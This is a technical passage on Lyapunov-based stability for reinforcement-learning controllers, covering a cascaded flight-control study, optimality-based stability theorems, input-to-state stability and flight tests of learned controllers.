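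Transitions recorded on the machine contain no integration error, since the next state is measured. They still omit what happens between measurements. The cart that alternates between speeds 1 and −1 is at position 0 at every sample, so it would seem never to move if we looked only at its recorded positions. Nešić and colleagues show that motion between samples also stays bounded if the policy's actions remain bounded as the sampling period shrinks.

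## Adding the increment to the actor's loss: a flight-control study

A designer can also leave the cost unchanged and add the increment to the loss that trains the actor. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this over a grid of states and then checked each state separately. Li and van Kampen adapted that objective, without the grid or the check, to a flight controller that learns while it flies. In their simulations, the new term barely changed one of the controller's two loops, and the other loop improved, but probably for a different reason.

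### The vehicle and its two agents

The simulated vehicle weighs 204 kilograms and flies at 948 metres per second. Its coefficients come from a 1995 study of missile autopilots. The model covers only pitching motion and has two state variables: the angle of attack α, which is the angle between the vehicle's axis and the oncoming air, and the pitch rate q, at which the nose rises or falls. The action is the deflection δ of a control surface, up to 20 degrees either way. Near α = 0 the equations reduce to roughly

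α̇ = −0.61α − 0.12δ + q,
q̇ = −3.3α − 13.4δ,

in degrees and seconds. The full model adds the cosine of α and higher powers of α. Near zero the vehicle is stable without any control, so the controller's job is to follow a changing command, not to prevent divergence. The units of the second equation balance only with an extra factor of gravitational acceleration, so the printed constants make the pitching moments about ten times too weak. Every run used the same model, so this does not favour either side of a comparison.

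The surface acts on α mainly through q, which gives an algorithm that looks one step ahead a poor signal about how δ affects the error in α. Li and van Kampen therefore use two agents in a cascade. The outer agent reads α and its error and outputs a desired pitch rate q_ref, up to 20 degrees per second. The inner agent tries to produce that pitch rate by moving the surface. Each agent has its own actor and critic, all of them small networks with seven hidden units and random starting weights. The costs are

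outer: e_α² + 0.000005·q_ref², inner: e_q² + 0.00001·δ²,

where e_α and e_q are the predicted errors at the next step.

The two agents act every millisecond with γ = 0.6. A cost 10 milliseconds ahead therefore has only 0.6% of the weight of an immediate cost, so each critic's estimate depends mostly on the next few milliseconds.

The set-up comes from a companion study, *Improving Action Smoothness for a Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System* (Li and van Kampen, 2025). Without further measures, the cascade learned to switch its commands violently and eventually lost track of the reference. The study solved this by penalizing the change in each actor's output from one step to the next and by adding a low-pass filter that removes fast oscillations from q_ref before it reaches the inner agent. In an extended version of the study, a single actor used in place of the cascade failed to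 follow the command. The experiments with the increment kept the cascade, the penalty and the filter.

### Learning from a model identified in flight

The learning algorithm is incremental heuristic dynamic programming (IHDP), which Zhou introduced in 2016. A Delft dissertation, *Online reinforcement learning control for aerospace systems* (2018), proposed a related family of incremental methods. IHDP does not need the vehicle's equations. It predicts the next change in the state from the latest changes in state and action:

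Δα_{t+1} = F₁Δα_t + G₁Δq_t,
Δq_{t+1} = F₂Δq_t + G₂Δδ_t.

In these two equations Δ means the change since the previous step, not the increment of V. The four coefficients are estimates that hold only near the present state. After each measurement, recursive least squares compares the predicted change with the actual one and corrects the coefficients, giving older data less weight. An earlier paper, *Stability Analysis for Incremental Adaptive Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors* (Li and van Kampen, 2024), recommends a forgetting factor between 0.9 and 0.995. At one step per millisecond, that gives the model a memory of about 10 to 200 milliseconds.

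Within each millisecond the algorithm then does the following:

1. It predicts the next state and updates the critic until the gap in the Bellman equation falls below a threshold.
2. It updates the actor until the actor's loss stops falling.
3. It repeats both steps, three times in all, with a cap of 50 on the number of updates.

To update the actor, the algorithm estimates how a change in the action would change the next value. It multiplies the slope of the cost and the critic at the predicted state by the estimated effect of the action, G₁ or G₂. According to the companion study, a rough estimate of this effect is enough if its sign is right. If the sign is wrong, every update moves the actor in the wrong direction.

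### From the constrained objective to the simplified loss

Li and van Kampen start from the objective described in the previous section, which adds λ times the amount by which a state fails the decrease test:

c(x, π(x)) + γJ(x_next) + λ[u_n(x) − V(x) + L_Δv·τ],

where u_n(x) is an upper bound on V at the next state and L_Δv·τ is the margin for untested states. They set λ by hand, drop V(x) because the policy's weights do not affect it, and drop the margin as a constant. They also replace the upper bound with the predicted value itself. That leaves

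c(x_t, u_t) + γJ(x_{t+1}) + λV(x_{t+1}).

As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' experiment, the candidate V is the critic J, so this is the same as

c(x_t, u_t) + (γ + λ)J(x_{t+1}).

The increment acts as a heavier weight on the value of the next state in the actor's loss. The critic still learns the original cost with the original γ, unlike when the increment is added to the reward.

V(x_t) is the same whatever the actor does, so dropping it from this loss is harmless. It would matter if the loss penalized only states where V fails to fall fast enough, as the clipped reward for walking robots does, because V(x_t) would then affect whether the penalty applied. Where V already fell fast enough, that penalty would not train the actor to lower V further, whereas the simplified loss still does.

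The margin's factor L_Δv grows with the steepness of the policy, so it is constant only if training caps that steepness. The simplified loss has no such cap. In the running example with V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, raising the gain from 0.7 to 1.2 increases L_Δv from 6.08 to 7.28. Only the full objective penalizes this increase. The smoothness penalty partly compensates for the missing term in the simplified loss, but only along the path the vehicle flies.

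Li and van Kampen write that their measure accounts for discretization and prediction errors. The inequality they derive does, but the loss that trains the actor includes no allowance for either.

### Testing the derivation

The derivation begins soundly, with the margin test from the previous section. With all the allowances for error collected in m, the condition

predicted change + m ≤ 0

guarantees that V does not rise. Li and van Kampen correctly call it sufficient but not necessary.

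They then take a second route through absolute values, which leads to

|predicted change| ≥ m.

This inequality limits the size of the change but not its sign. With m = 0.1, a predicted rise of 0.5 satisfies it, although V must then rise by at least 0.4. The final test, which requires the bound on the next value to lie below V(x) minus the margin, does not follow from this inequality but does follow, with a strict inequality, from the first one. The final test is therefore still usable, and the intermediate step is unnecessary. Implementations should use the signed version.

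Each critic ends in an absolute value, which ensures that the candidate V is never negative. The companion study says this makes V positive definite, but V can still be zero when the error is not. For example, if the network's raw output is e² − 0.01, the critic gives 0.01 at zero error and zero at errors of ±0.1. An actor that lowers this V will steer towards an error of ±0.1.

### What the simulations showed

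The commanded angle of attack was a sine wave with an amplitude of 10 degrees and a period of 10 seconds, and the runs lasted 40 seconds. The first comparison set the outer agent's weight λ₁ to 0 or 500. Both controllers followed the command. With λ₁ = 500 the error was slightly smaller between 5 and 10 seconds, and the outer critic's value fell slightly faster. Li and van Kampen call the improvement marginal.

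The second comparison kept λ₁ = 500 and set the inner agent's weight λ₂ to 0 or 0.1. With λ₂ = 0.1, the pitch-rate error was smoother and smaller from 20 to 40 seconds. But the outer agents learned slightly different behaviour in the two runs, so the inner agents followed different commands. The inner critic's value also peaked higher with λ₂ = 0.1. Li and van Kampen attribute this to the different commands, although they report that the command between 6 and 8 seconds was higher with λ₂ = 0. They recommend giving both controllers the same reference in future work. The plots show a single run for each setting, so chance could also explain a difference of this size.

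### How much the weights could have mattered

A rough calculation helps separate these possibilities. Suppose each action directly changes its own loop's error, and ignore aerodynamic forces, delays, the smoothness penalty and changes in the command. In one millisecond, a pitch-rate command of 1 degree per second then moves α by 0.001 degrees, and a deflection of 1 degree changes q by about 0.013 degrees per second. The table gives the feedback gain that minimizes each loss once the actor and critic have settled, and the share of the error this gain would remove in a millisecond.

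| Agent | λ | Weight on next value, γ + λ | Best gain | Error removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0 | 0.6 | 264 | 26% |
| Outer | 500 | 500.6 | 998 | 99.8% |
| Inner | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 | 95% |
| Inner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 70.7 | 95% |

For the inner agent, λ₂ = 0.1 changes the best gain by less than 0.1%, because the penalty for moving the surface is so small that the agent should already remove nearly all of the error it can. While the agent is still learning and its error changes slowly, the extra weight can increase the pull towards lower error by only about 10%. The smoother tracking in the second comparison therefore probably came from the different commands or from chance.

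The outer agent's weight is large enough to matter, but it requires removing 99.8% of the error in a millisecond, which the vehicle cannot do. The pitch rate would have to follow its command at once, but in that time the surface's actuator completes only 18% of a commanded change, and the low-pass filter passes about 0.02% of a sudden change in q_ref. The actor's update ignores this delay and treats the command as if it were already the pitch rate. Measuring the increment over 50 or 100 milliseconds would give the command time to take effect.

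The running example shows the same tendency without any delay. With cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.5, the optimal loop is 1.056x, which diverges. Adding the critic's next value with a moderate weight, λ = 1, corrects the short horizon, and the loop becomes 0.718x once the actor and critic settle. With a very large weight, λ = 500, the controller ignores effort. The loop becomes 0.002x, which removes almost all the error in one step, but the discounted cost is more than five times the optimum.

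The optimizer may also have reduced the effect of λ₁. The listed settings include Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size. If one term dominates the loss, multiplying it by 500 barely changes Adam's updates. Early in training the errors are large and the tracking terms probably dominate with or without λ₁, so both outer agents would learn at nearly the same speed. The study's appendix instead gives the updates as plain gradient descent, where the same weight would make the steps hundreds of times larger.

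### When the target moves

Lyapunov's theorem requires the target to be a rest point of the closed loop. For a tracking controller, the natural target is zero error, but zero error is generally not a rest point when the reference moves. Li and van Kampen set the error to zero in their equations and find that its rate of change is generally not zero.

When the sine reference passes through zero on its way up, it is rising at 6.3 degrees per second, so the vehicle needs a pitch rate of about 6.3 degrees per second to keep up. Half a period later it needs about −6.3. In Li and van Kampen's equilibrium analysis, the outer actor receives only α and the error, which are both zero at these two moments if tracking is perfect. It would then have to give two different commands for the same inputs, so some error is unavoidable. A higher gain reduces this error but does not remove it. At the crossing,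 the error is about 0.6 degrees with a gain of 10 and about 0.02 degrees with a gain of 264.

Li and van Kampen describe the result as an equilibrium that moves with the reference and the actor's weights. Their definition requires an equilibrium to stay at rest for all time, so a moving point does not strictly qualify. These are the points where the error would come to rest if the reference and the weights stopped changing.

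A stable loop can then have a rising V. Let the running example follow a reference r that increases by 0.1 at each step, with error e = x − r and policy u = −0.7e − 0.2r. The error obeys

e_{t+1} = 0.5e_t − 0.1

and converges to −0.2 from every start. If the error begins at zero, V = e² climbs from 0 to 0.04. V rises whenever e lies between −0.2 and about 0.07, and a penalty on the increment blames the policy for all of it. Adding the reference's next change to the action, u = −0.7e − 0.2r + 0.1, makes the loop e_{t+1} = 0.5e_t, and V falls again. The better remedy is therefore to give the actor the reference's rate of change, not to raise λ.

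Predicting the next error can introduce a related mistake. Their 2024 stability analysis leaves the reference's own change out of this prediction. If the vehicle follows a rising reference at a constant distance below it, the real error stays the same, but the predicted error shrinks because the prediction moves only the vehicle. At the steepest part of this sine wave, the discrepancy is 0.006 degrees per step, enough to make V appear to fall when it does not. A designer who knows the next reference value should use it in the prediction.

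### When the critic changes

Li and van Kampen plot the difference between the critic's successive outputs. During online learning, two things change between those outputs: the state and the critic. Writing V_t for the critic at step t,

V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − V_t(x_t) = [V_t(x_{t+1}) − V_t(x_t)] + [V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − V_t(x_{t+1})].

The first bracket is the increment in Lyapunov's sense, the change in one fixed function between two states. The second is the effect of retraining the critic. If the error stays at 0.5 while the critic changes from e² to 1.3e², the plotted increment is +0.075, all of it due to retraining.

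This may matter for the early rise in the outer critic's value, which Li and van Kampen attribute to feedback gains that were still too low to track the reference. In the companion study, the critics also took about 10 seconds to settle from their random starting weights. Part of the rise may therefore come from the critic learning to assign higher values to errors. Recomputing V along the whole recorded flight with the critic's final weights would test this.

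In the cascade, each critic covers only its own agent's error, and the outer agent's output is the inner agent's reference. V can fall for one loop while rising for the other, and the study does not combine the two functions into one for the whole vehicle.

### Diagnosing a weight that does not help

Li and van Kampen first blame the smoothness penalty, which discourages the quick actions that would lower V. If they are right, the gradients of the value and smoothness terms with respect to the actor's weights should point in opposite directions, and relaxing the penalty with λ fixed should make V fall faster. This is plausible because the outer smoothness weight appears to be ten times its value in the companion study. The smoothness term also gains relative influence as tracking improves. For a feedback gain, the gradient of the value term shrinks with the square of the error, while that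 of the smoothness term shrinks with the change in error from step to step. If all errors halve, the value gradient drops to a quarter and the smoothness gradient only to half.

The extended version of Li and van Kampen's smoothness study shows that too much smoothing increases the error in α. It kept the trained actors fixed, varied the vehicle's aerodynamics by up to 30%, and measured the average error. The controller with the strongest inner smoothing had an error of 0.28 degrees, compared with 0.05 degrees for one with a milder setting. The controller with the weakest smoothing had an error of 0.15 degrees and kept switching its commands.

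The study's next explanation is that the gradient of V vanishes as the error approaches zero. If so, the logged gradient and error would shrink together. Raising λ would then be a poor response, because little error is left to correct and a larger λ may only excite oscillations. A gradient that vanishes while errors are large has a different cause. The actors end in a tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, so an actor stuck at its limit stops learning. Logging the input to the tanh distinguishes the two causes. In the companion study's run without smoothing, the inputs reached 2 to 4, where the slope is below 0.1. In the extended version, the outer actor's inputs reached 7.5 to 10, where the slope is below 0.001.

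Finally, Li and van Kampen suggest that too large a weight can push the policy past its optimum. In the running example at x = 1, suppose plain gradient descent minimizes the loss w(1.2 − k)² over the gain k with a learning rate of 0.001. With w = 500, one update lands exactly on k = 1.2, but with w = 1,100 each update overshoots 1.2 by more than the gain's previous distance from it, so the gain diverges. In the log, the predicted V at the next state would rise after an actor update, and the gain would jump back and forth. A gain that has settled too high also makes the error alternate in sign. Freezing the actor briefly distinguishes the two causes, because the oscillation persists if the gain is too high and stops if the updates are too large.

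With such a short horizon, the critic is close to a multiple of the squared error, so a larger weight on the tracking error in the ordinary cost could have much of the same effect as λ. Any trial of λ therefore also needs runs with λ = 0 and a larger tracking weight, on the same reference and over several random starts, to show whether the increment adds anything.

### Related controllers in real flight

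Learned controllers have flown on real aircraft, though the best-documented flights did not use the increment. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, describe a programme that NASA and Boeing ran on a modified F-15B from 1999 to 2009. Its later flights added an online neural network to a conventional control law, without reinforcement learning. The network improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. Results with control-surface faults ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations that involved the pilot. Emami and colleagues warn that aggressive learning can produce high gains that saturate actuators and excite motions missing from the model. A large λ carries the same danger. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021)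 reports field experiments with fixed-wing drones.

The controller most similar to Li and van Kampen's flew on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet, in November 2022 and August 2023. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes these flights as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in an automatic flight control system for this class of aircraft. The controller identified an incremental model in flight, as IHDP does, but used a quadratic estimate of the cost-to-go instead of a neural critic. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that minimizes this cost, with no separate term for the increment.

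The controller started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft and learned to follow a pitch-rate or roll-rate command. It met the criteria in 16 of 21 trials. All five failures occurred in the first ten trials, in which it learned the model, then the policy, and then flew with both fixed. In the 11 later trials it updated everything continuously and succeeded every time, including with the landing gear down or the flaps extended. The team had gained experience by then, so continuous learning may not fully explain the improvement. A heavier weight on the tracking error improved tracking but made the elevator oscillate more, much as one would expect from a larger λ.

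Computing time was also more limited than in the simulations. In the staged trials, the flight computer updated the cost estimate 20 times a second, whereas Li and van Kampen's simulated agents may make dozens of updates every millisecond.

In two of the failed trials, the identified model had its signs reversed, and in one of these the controller's commands were also reversed. With such a model, an actor trained to lower the predicted V would raise the real V. Because the loss would still look normal, a designer who uses the increment in flight should log both the predicted and measured changes in V and check that their signs agree.

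## What is guaranteed if training finds a good policy

The theorems on the increment assume that training has found the optimal policy, or one close to it, and prove that the closed loop is then stable. If the policy meets its assumptions, a theorem can cover a whole region of starting states, whereas an experiment covers only the ones tried. The proofs also show what makes the loop stable, which is not always the increment.

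### Policies that are close enough to optimal

Westenbroek and colleagues add the change in a fixed candidate Lyapunov function W to a cost c(x, u) = Q(x) + R(u), where Q penalizes the state and R penalizes the action. J̃ is the policy's discounted sum of this new cost. A step that lowers W far enough has a negative cost, so J̃ can be negative and cannot itself serve as a Lyapunov function. They use U = W + γJ̃ instead.

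The Bellman equation for the new cost is

J̃(x_t) = c_t + W(x_{t+1}) − W(x_t) + γJ̃(x_{t+1}).

Moving W(x_{t+1}) and γJ̃(x_{t+1}) to one side gives U(x_{t+1}) = W(x_t) + J̃(x_t) − c_t, and subtracting U(x_t) leaves

U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t) = −c_t + (1 − γ)J̃(x_t).

Now suppose that the optimal J̃ is at most C̃·Q(x) at every state, and that the policy's own J̃ exceeds the optimum by at most ẽ·Q(x). Since c_t is at least Q(x_t), U changes by at most

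−[1 − (1 − γ)(C̃ + ẽ)]·Q(x_t).

This is negative everywhere except at the target if C̃ + ẽ < 1/(1 − γ), which is the theorem's condition.

U must also be positive definite, even though J̃ can be negative. The appendix proves this with the identity for summed increments:

J̃(x_0) = −W(x_0) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t W(x_{t+1}) + Σ γ^t c_t.

Neither sum can be negative, and the second is at least Q(x_0) because its first term is. So J̃ is at least −W + Q, and U is at least (1 − γ)W + γQ, which is positive away from the target for every γ from 0 to 1.

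At the target, Q is zero, so the assumptions require J̃ to be at most zero there. The lower bound requires it to be at least zero. Both hold only if the policy keeps the system at rest at no cost. A network whose output at the target is slightly wrong pays a positive cost where Q = 0, so no value of ẽ, however large, makes the theorem apply to it. (The paper's definition of the optimality gap has its sign reversed, but the proof uses the gap correctly.)

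Olkin and colleagues remark that this theorem proves asymptotic but not exponential stability. But if W and Q are quadratic, the same inequalities also imply exponential stability, because U lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖² and decreases by at least a positive multiple of ‖x‖² at each step.

### How much the increment relaxes the condition

Suppose again that at every state some action can lower W by at least the cost of the step. A policy that always takes such an action never has a positive new cost at any step, so its total is at most zero, and so is the optimal total. Then C̃ can be zero or less, and the condition holds for the optimal policy at every discount factor. Westenbroek and colleagues took this argument from model-predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions at each step and applies only the first. Designers of these controllers have long used a control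 Lyapunov function as the cost of the plan's final state so that a short plan is enough.

C̃ + ẽ bounds the policy's own J̃ divided by Q, so one can apply the condition without knowing the optimum. The table applies it to the running example, x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t with cost x² + 10u² and W = 10x². C is the counterpart of C̃ for the original cost. The last two columns give the gains k in u = −kx that the condition certifies.

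| γ | Limit 1/(1 − γ) | C, original cost | C̃, with increment | Gains certified, original cost | Gains certified, with increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.80 | none | 0.23 to 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.73 | −2.22 | none | 0.22 to 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.11 | −2.87 | 0.23 to 0.91 | 0.21 to 1.36 |

With the increment, the condition certifies policies at discount factors where it certifies none with the original cost, and at γ = 0.9 it allows a much larger gap from the optimum. The badly scaled candidate W = x² fails the condition at γ = 0, where C̃ = 1.31 exceeds the limit of 1 and the resulting loop diverges.

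If no action can lower W at some states, C̃ may be positive and may grow as γ shrinks. Westenbroek and colleagues say that W dominates the cost above a given discount factor if adding the increment never raises the optimal total at any γ from that value up to 1. Every candidate dominates at γ = 1. They leave open how to find the lowest such discount factor for a given W, which a designer with a rough candidate would want to know.

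Even the widest range in the table covers only part of the stabilizing gains, which run from 0.2 to 2.2. In larger systems the condition can be far more conservative. De Brusse and colleagues examined the two-variable system mentioned earlier, whose optimal policy is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. A test of the same type, which also counts the action cost and is therefore easier to pass, certifies the optimal policy only when γ is at least 0.97. Their own test, which does not construct a Lyapunov function, certifies it when γ is at least 0.30.

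They also prove that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the optimal loop is stable exactly when γJ plus some quadratic function is a Lyapunov function. The candidate W has a similar role in U = W + γJ̃. A policy that fails the test may therefore still be sound, and the value function may need a different correction.

### The optimal policy for a cost built from V

The humanoid experiments used V itself in the reward, along with a penalty when V falls too slowly. Olkin and colleagues first analyse a simplified version of this reward, written as a cost:

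c(x, u) = w_v V(x) + w_d max(0, ΔV + κV(x)).

The proof assumes that V lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖², that some controller μ achieves ΔV ≤ −κV at every state of the region, and that an optimal policy exists with a finite, continuous optimal cost J*. It then shows in four steps that the optimal policy is exponentially stable.

1. The optimal cost is at least the cost of the current step, so J*(x) ≥ w_v V(x).
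2. Under μ the penalty is always zero and V shrinks at least as fast as (1 − κ)^t. The optimal policy costs no more than μ, so J*(x) ≤ w_v V(x)/(1 − γ(1 − κ)).
3. By the Bellman equation, γJ*(x_{t+1}) = J*(x_t) − c_t, and c_t is at least w_v V(x_t). By step 2, w_v V(x_t) is at least (1 − γ(1 − κ))J*(x_t). Substituting this gives J*(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)J*(x_t).
4. J* therefore shrinks geometrically, and the bounds from steps 1 and 2 turn this into a bound on V:

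V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x_0)/(1 − γ(1 − κ)).

J* falls at every step, but V may rise at some steps. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.05, the bound starts at 16.8 times V(x_0) and takes about 55 steps to fall to V(x_0). The result is also local, covering only starting states in a level set of V small enough that the trajectory cannot leave the region where the assumptions hold.

In continuous time, Olkin and colleagues must also assume that the closed loop is Lipschitz to prove exponential stability. Without this assumption, the state might approach the target so quickly that J* would be tiny compared with V. This cannot happen in discrete time, because J* always includes the whole first step.

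### The same proof without the decay penalty

The proof still works line for line if w_d is set to zero, which removes the increment from the cost. The penalty can be dropped in step 1 because it is never negative, and step 2 uses a controller for which it is always zero. None of the bounds contain w_d. The guarantee comes from including V in the cost at each time step and from the existence of a controller that can lower V.

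The κ in the reward does not set the guaranteed rate either. If μ can lower V by a larger fraction α at each step, step 2 and everything after it hold with α in place of κ. In the running example with V = x² and no penalty on effort, some action brings the state to zero in one step, so α = 1. The optimal policy without a decay penalty takes that action for any positive γ.

A heavy decay penalty does add something, namely that V itself falls. The cost of a single step cannot exceed J*, so step 2 limits the penalty that the optimal policy can incur. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.05, this means that

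ΔV ≤ (−0.05 + 15.8·w_v/w_d)V,

which is negative once w_d is more than about 316 times w_v. The penalty also matters at γ = 0, which the theorem excludes. There the charge for the current V is the same whatever the policy does, and only the penalty gives it a reason to act.

The penalty may still help the learning algorithm find a good policy sooner, because it gives an immediate signal about each action. The theorem covers only the policy that a perfect search would end with, not the speed of the search.

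### The reward used in practice

The simplified cost does not penalize actions, which is unrealistic and makes stability easy. In the running example, the penalty on effort made the discounted optimum diverge. The reward used on robots includes such a penalty, and its tracking term levels off far from the reference. Olkin and colleagues therefore prove a second result for the two-term reward from the humanoid experiments, which has a tracking term w_v exp(−V/σ²) and an action penalty w_u‖u‖². The scale σ² sets how large V can grow before the tracking reward fades.

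Subtracting this reward from its maximum, w_v, gives a cost that is never negative. The tracking part of the cost is w_v(1 − exp(−V/σ²)). Near the target, it is close to w_v V/σ², as in the simplified version, but it approaches w_v as V grows. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses a similar conversion. Its Lyapunov function is 1/(1 − γ) minus the value function, and it also concludes that the optimal controller is exponentially stabilizing.

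The proof follows the same four steps, but the flattening weakens the lower bound on the cost, and the action charge raises the upper bound. Let c̄ be the largest V in the region, and let r be the largest ratio, under μ, of the action charge to w_v V/σ². The condition for J* to fall at every step then rearranges to

(1 + r)·exp(c̄/σ²) < 1 + γκ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05 and no action charge, the right-hand side is 5.95, so c̄ must be below 1.78σ². At that distance the tracking term has dropped to 17% of its maximum. The table gives the limit on V for other discount factors, with κ = 0.05 throughout.

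| γ | No action charge (r = 0) | Action charge up to w_v V/σ² (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37σ² | no region |
| 0.95 | 0.67σ² | no region |
| 0.99 | 1.78σ² | 1.09σ² |
| 0.999 | 3.93σ² | 3.24σ² |

Unlike the simplified cost, this cost requires a discount factor close to 1 when actions are heavily penalized. The condition again does not include the decay weight w_d.

The guarantee does not cover a start with V just below 1.78σ², because V may rise before it falls and must stay below that limit throughout. J* is at least 0.83w_v at the limit, and at most 16.8w_v V/σ² from a start with value V. To be sure that the trajectory never reaches the limit, V must therefore start below about 0.05σ². When V is quadratic, that level set is only a sixth as wide as the one at the limit. If μ can halve V at each step, the same calculation allows starts up to about 0.5σ².

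These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the optimal policy may well converge from much further away. They still give a designer a reason to choose σ² large enough to cover the errors the robot will meet. But a very large σ² shrinks the tracking penalty relative to the action penalty, which raises r.

### Small errors in the action

A trained policy will differ from the optimal one. One way to describe the consequences is input-to-state stability, which allows for a disturbance at each step. If no disturbance is larger than d̄, the state must satisfy

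‖x_t‖ ≤ Mρ^t‖x_0‖ + g(d̄),

where M is a constant, ρ is below 1, and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. The effect of the starting state dies out, but the effect of the disturbance can remain.

Olkin and colleagues apply this to a learned policy whose action is within a fixed distance of the optimal action at every state. If the dynamics are Lipschitz, a bounded error in the action changes the next state by a bounded amount, and they treat this change as a disturbance. J* still falls by a fixed fraction at each step, apart from a bounded increase caused by the disturbance. The state therefore reaches a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the action error.

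The state need not reach the target if the policy's actions contain errors. In the running example with gain 0.7 and an action error of up to 0.1, the bound is |x_t| ≤ 0.5^t|x_0| + 0.2, and a constant error of 0.1 can hold the state at 0.2. The error has to shrink along with the state for the state to converge to zero. If the error is at most 0.1|x|, the state shrinks by at least 40% a step and tends to zero.

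The error must also be small enough to keep the state inside the region where J* falls. The stated result omits this condition, but its proof uses bounds that hold only inside that region. For example, with the motor limited to 1 unit, a state at 4.8 moves to 4.76 and on towards zero, but a single push of 0.3 on that step takes it to 5.06, and it never returns.

*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) gives an explicit limit of this kind for linear systems controlled by a network that imitates a model-predictive controller. If the network's largest error over the whole region is below a threshold, the closed loop is input-to-state stable and the state respects its constraints.

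Input-to-state stability limits how far the state can be from the target, but it doesn't limit how far the state can stray from the intended path. Pfrommer and colleagues describe a two-variable loop that shrinks the state at every step and rotates it, in opposite directions on the left and right halves of the plane. Suppose each step shrinks the state by 5% and rotates it by 0.3 radians, and states just below the target turn away from each other. Two trajectories that start at (0.001, −1) and (−0.001, −1) are then about 1.5 apart after five steps, although both end up at the target. A bound on the distance from the target may therefore not be enough for a robot that has to avoid obstacles.

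### Numerical checks of the theorems

To check their bounds, Olkin and colleagues numerically solved the optimal control problem for the double integrator (the cart on a frictionless track) in both continuous and discrete time. The optimal cost and trajectories stayed within the bounds. They also computed optimal trajectories for a cart-pole in continuous time, and these converged as predicted.

These calculations test the theorems in cases where they apply, so agreement is expected. A more informative test used a policy trained with PPO on the practical reward. Under this policy, the double integrator stayed within the bound for the optimal policy from 2,000 sampled starts. On a system with two state variables, a known V and no contacts, training can therefore come close enough to the optimum for the bound to hold.

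The bound is easy to meet, though. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05 and a region reaching V = σ², it allows the state to go at least 6.8 times as far from the target as it started, and then requires the distance to shrink by only about 0.6% a step. A simulation of limited length also cannot distinguish convergence to the target from convergence to a point very close to it, and input-to-state stability guarantees only the second for a policy with a small constant error.

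Finally, they trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow a periodic gait. Starting from a standstill, the robot approached the gait, and the error measured at each foot impact shrank from step to step. This result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the target is a repeating motion instead of a single state.

### From the optimal policy to a trained network

Each of these results needs a bound that holds at every state in a region, but training minimizes an average over sampled starts. The average gap can be small even if the gap is very large at a few states. For example, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, trained networks to imitate the optimal controller of a high-dimensional system that is unstable without control. A surprisingly large fraction of the networks failed to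 stabilize the system despite good accuracy on test data. In one simulation, the state followed the optimal trajectory closely for about 15 time units and then became unstable.

To address this, they built the known local solution into the controller, which adds the LQR action to the network's output and uses the subtraction described earlier to make the target a rest point. This removes the constant error that prevents the theorem of Westenbroek and colleagues from applying, though the network can still be wrong away from the target.

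Stopping early is another source of error. Value iteration computes the optimal cost in repeated sweeps, each of which replaces J(x) with the lowest available value of c(x, u) + γJ(next state). Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, study stopping once a sweep changes J by less than a chosen tolerance at every state of interest. In general they prove practical stability, which means the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target, and this neighbourhood shrinks with the tolerance. Convergence to the target itself requires further conditions, including a tolerance that shrinks as the state approaches the target.

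The tolerance has to be small enough, because J can change little in an early sweep even when the policy is still bad. In the running example without discounting, starting from J = 0, the first sweep changes J by x² and the second by 1.31x². A designer who accepts changes of up to x² would stop after the first sweep with the policy u = 0, under which the state diverges. Granzotto and colleagues also assume that each sweep is exact, but sweeps with a neural critic are not.

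Randomness also creates a gap between the trained policy and the theorems. PPO and SAC optimize a policy that samples its actions at random, but engineers usually deploy its average action. The average action that works best with noise may not be the best one without it, and Olkin and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The conclusion also changes if the machine itself is noisy. Suppose the policy in the running example halves the state while random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturb it. The expected increment of x² is then −0.75x² + 0.01, which is positive whenever |x| is below about 0.12. No policy can make the state settle at zero. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove a weaker property for such systems. For γ close enough to 1, the state keeps returning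 to the neighbourhood of a certain set with high probability, until a failure that on average takes a long time to occur. Policies further from the optimum generally return to a larger set. Moldenhauer and colleagues borrow the example of a robot walking on randomly rough ground, which will certainly fall one day but until then keeps returning to the same walking postures.

Walking and running also break the assumption that some action can always lower V. Olkin and colleagues model running as two phases, one with a foot on the ground and one in flight, joined by a reset map that changes the state abruptly. A proof for the whole gait would have to cover the resets as well as the phases. It would also have to replace the target state with a target cycle, for example by checking the state once per step, at impact.

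The policy is also limited in what it can express. The theorems compare the trained policy with the best possible function of the full state, but a real network has a fixed size, acts at a fixed frequency and often receives only part of the state. The outer flight-control agent, for example, can need opposite commands for the same inputs. In such cases even the best available network may be too far from the optimum for the theorems to apply.

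## Checking the trained controller and guarding it in operation

To find out whether a trained network is stable, an engineer freezes it and examines its closed loop directly, because the theorems about optimal policies do not establish this for a particular network. Recorded runs take little effort, but they cover only the states they visit. A computer proof covers a whole region, but so far such proofs have worked only for small systems. Where neither is enough, a monitor can track V during operation and hand control to a trusted controller when V stops falling.

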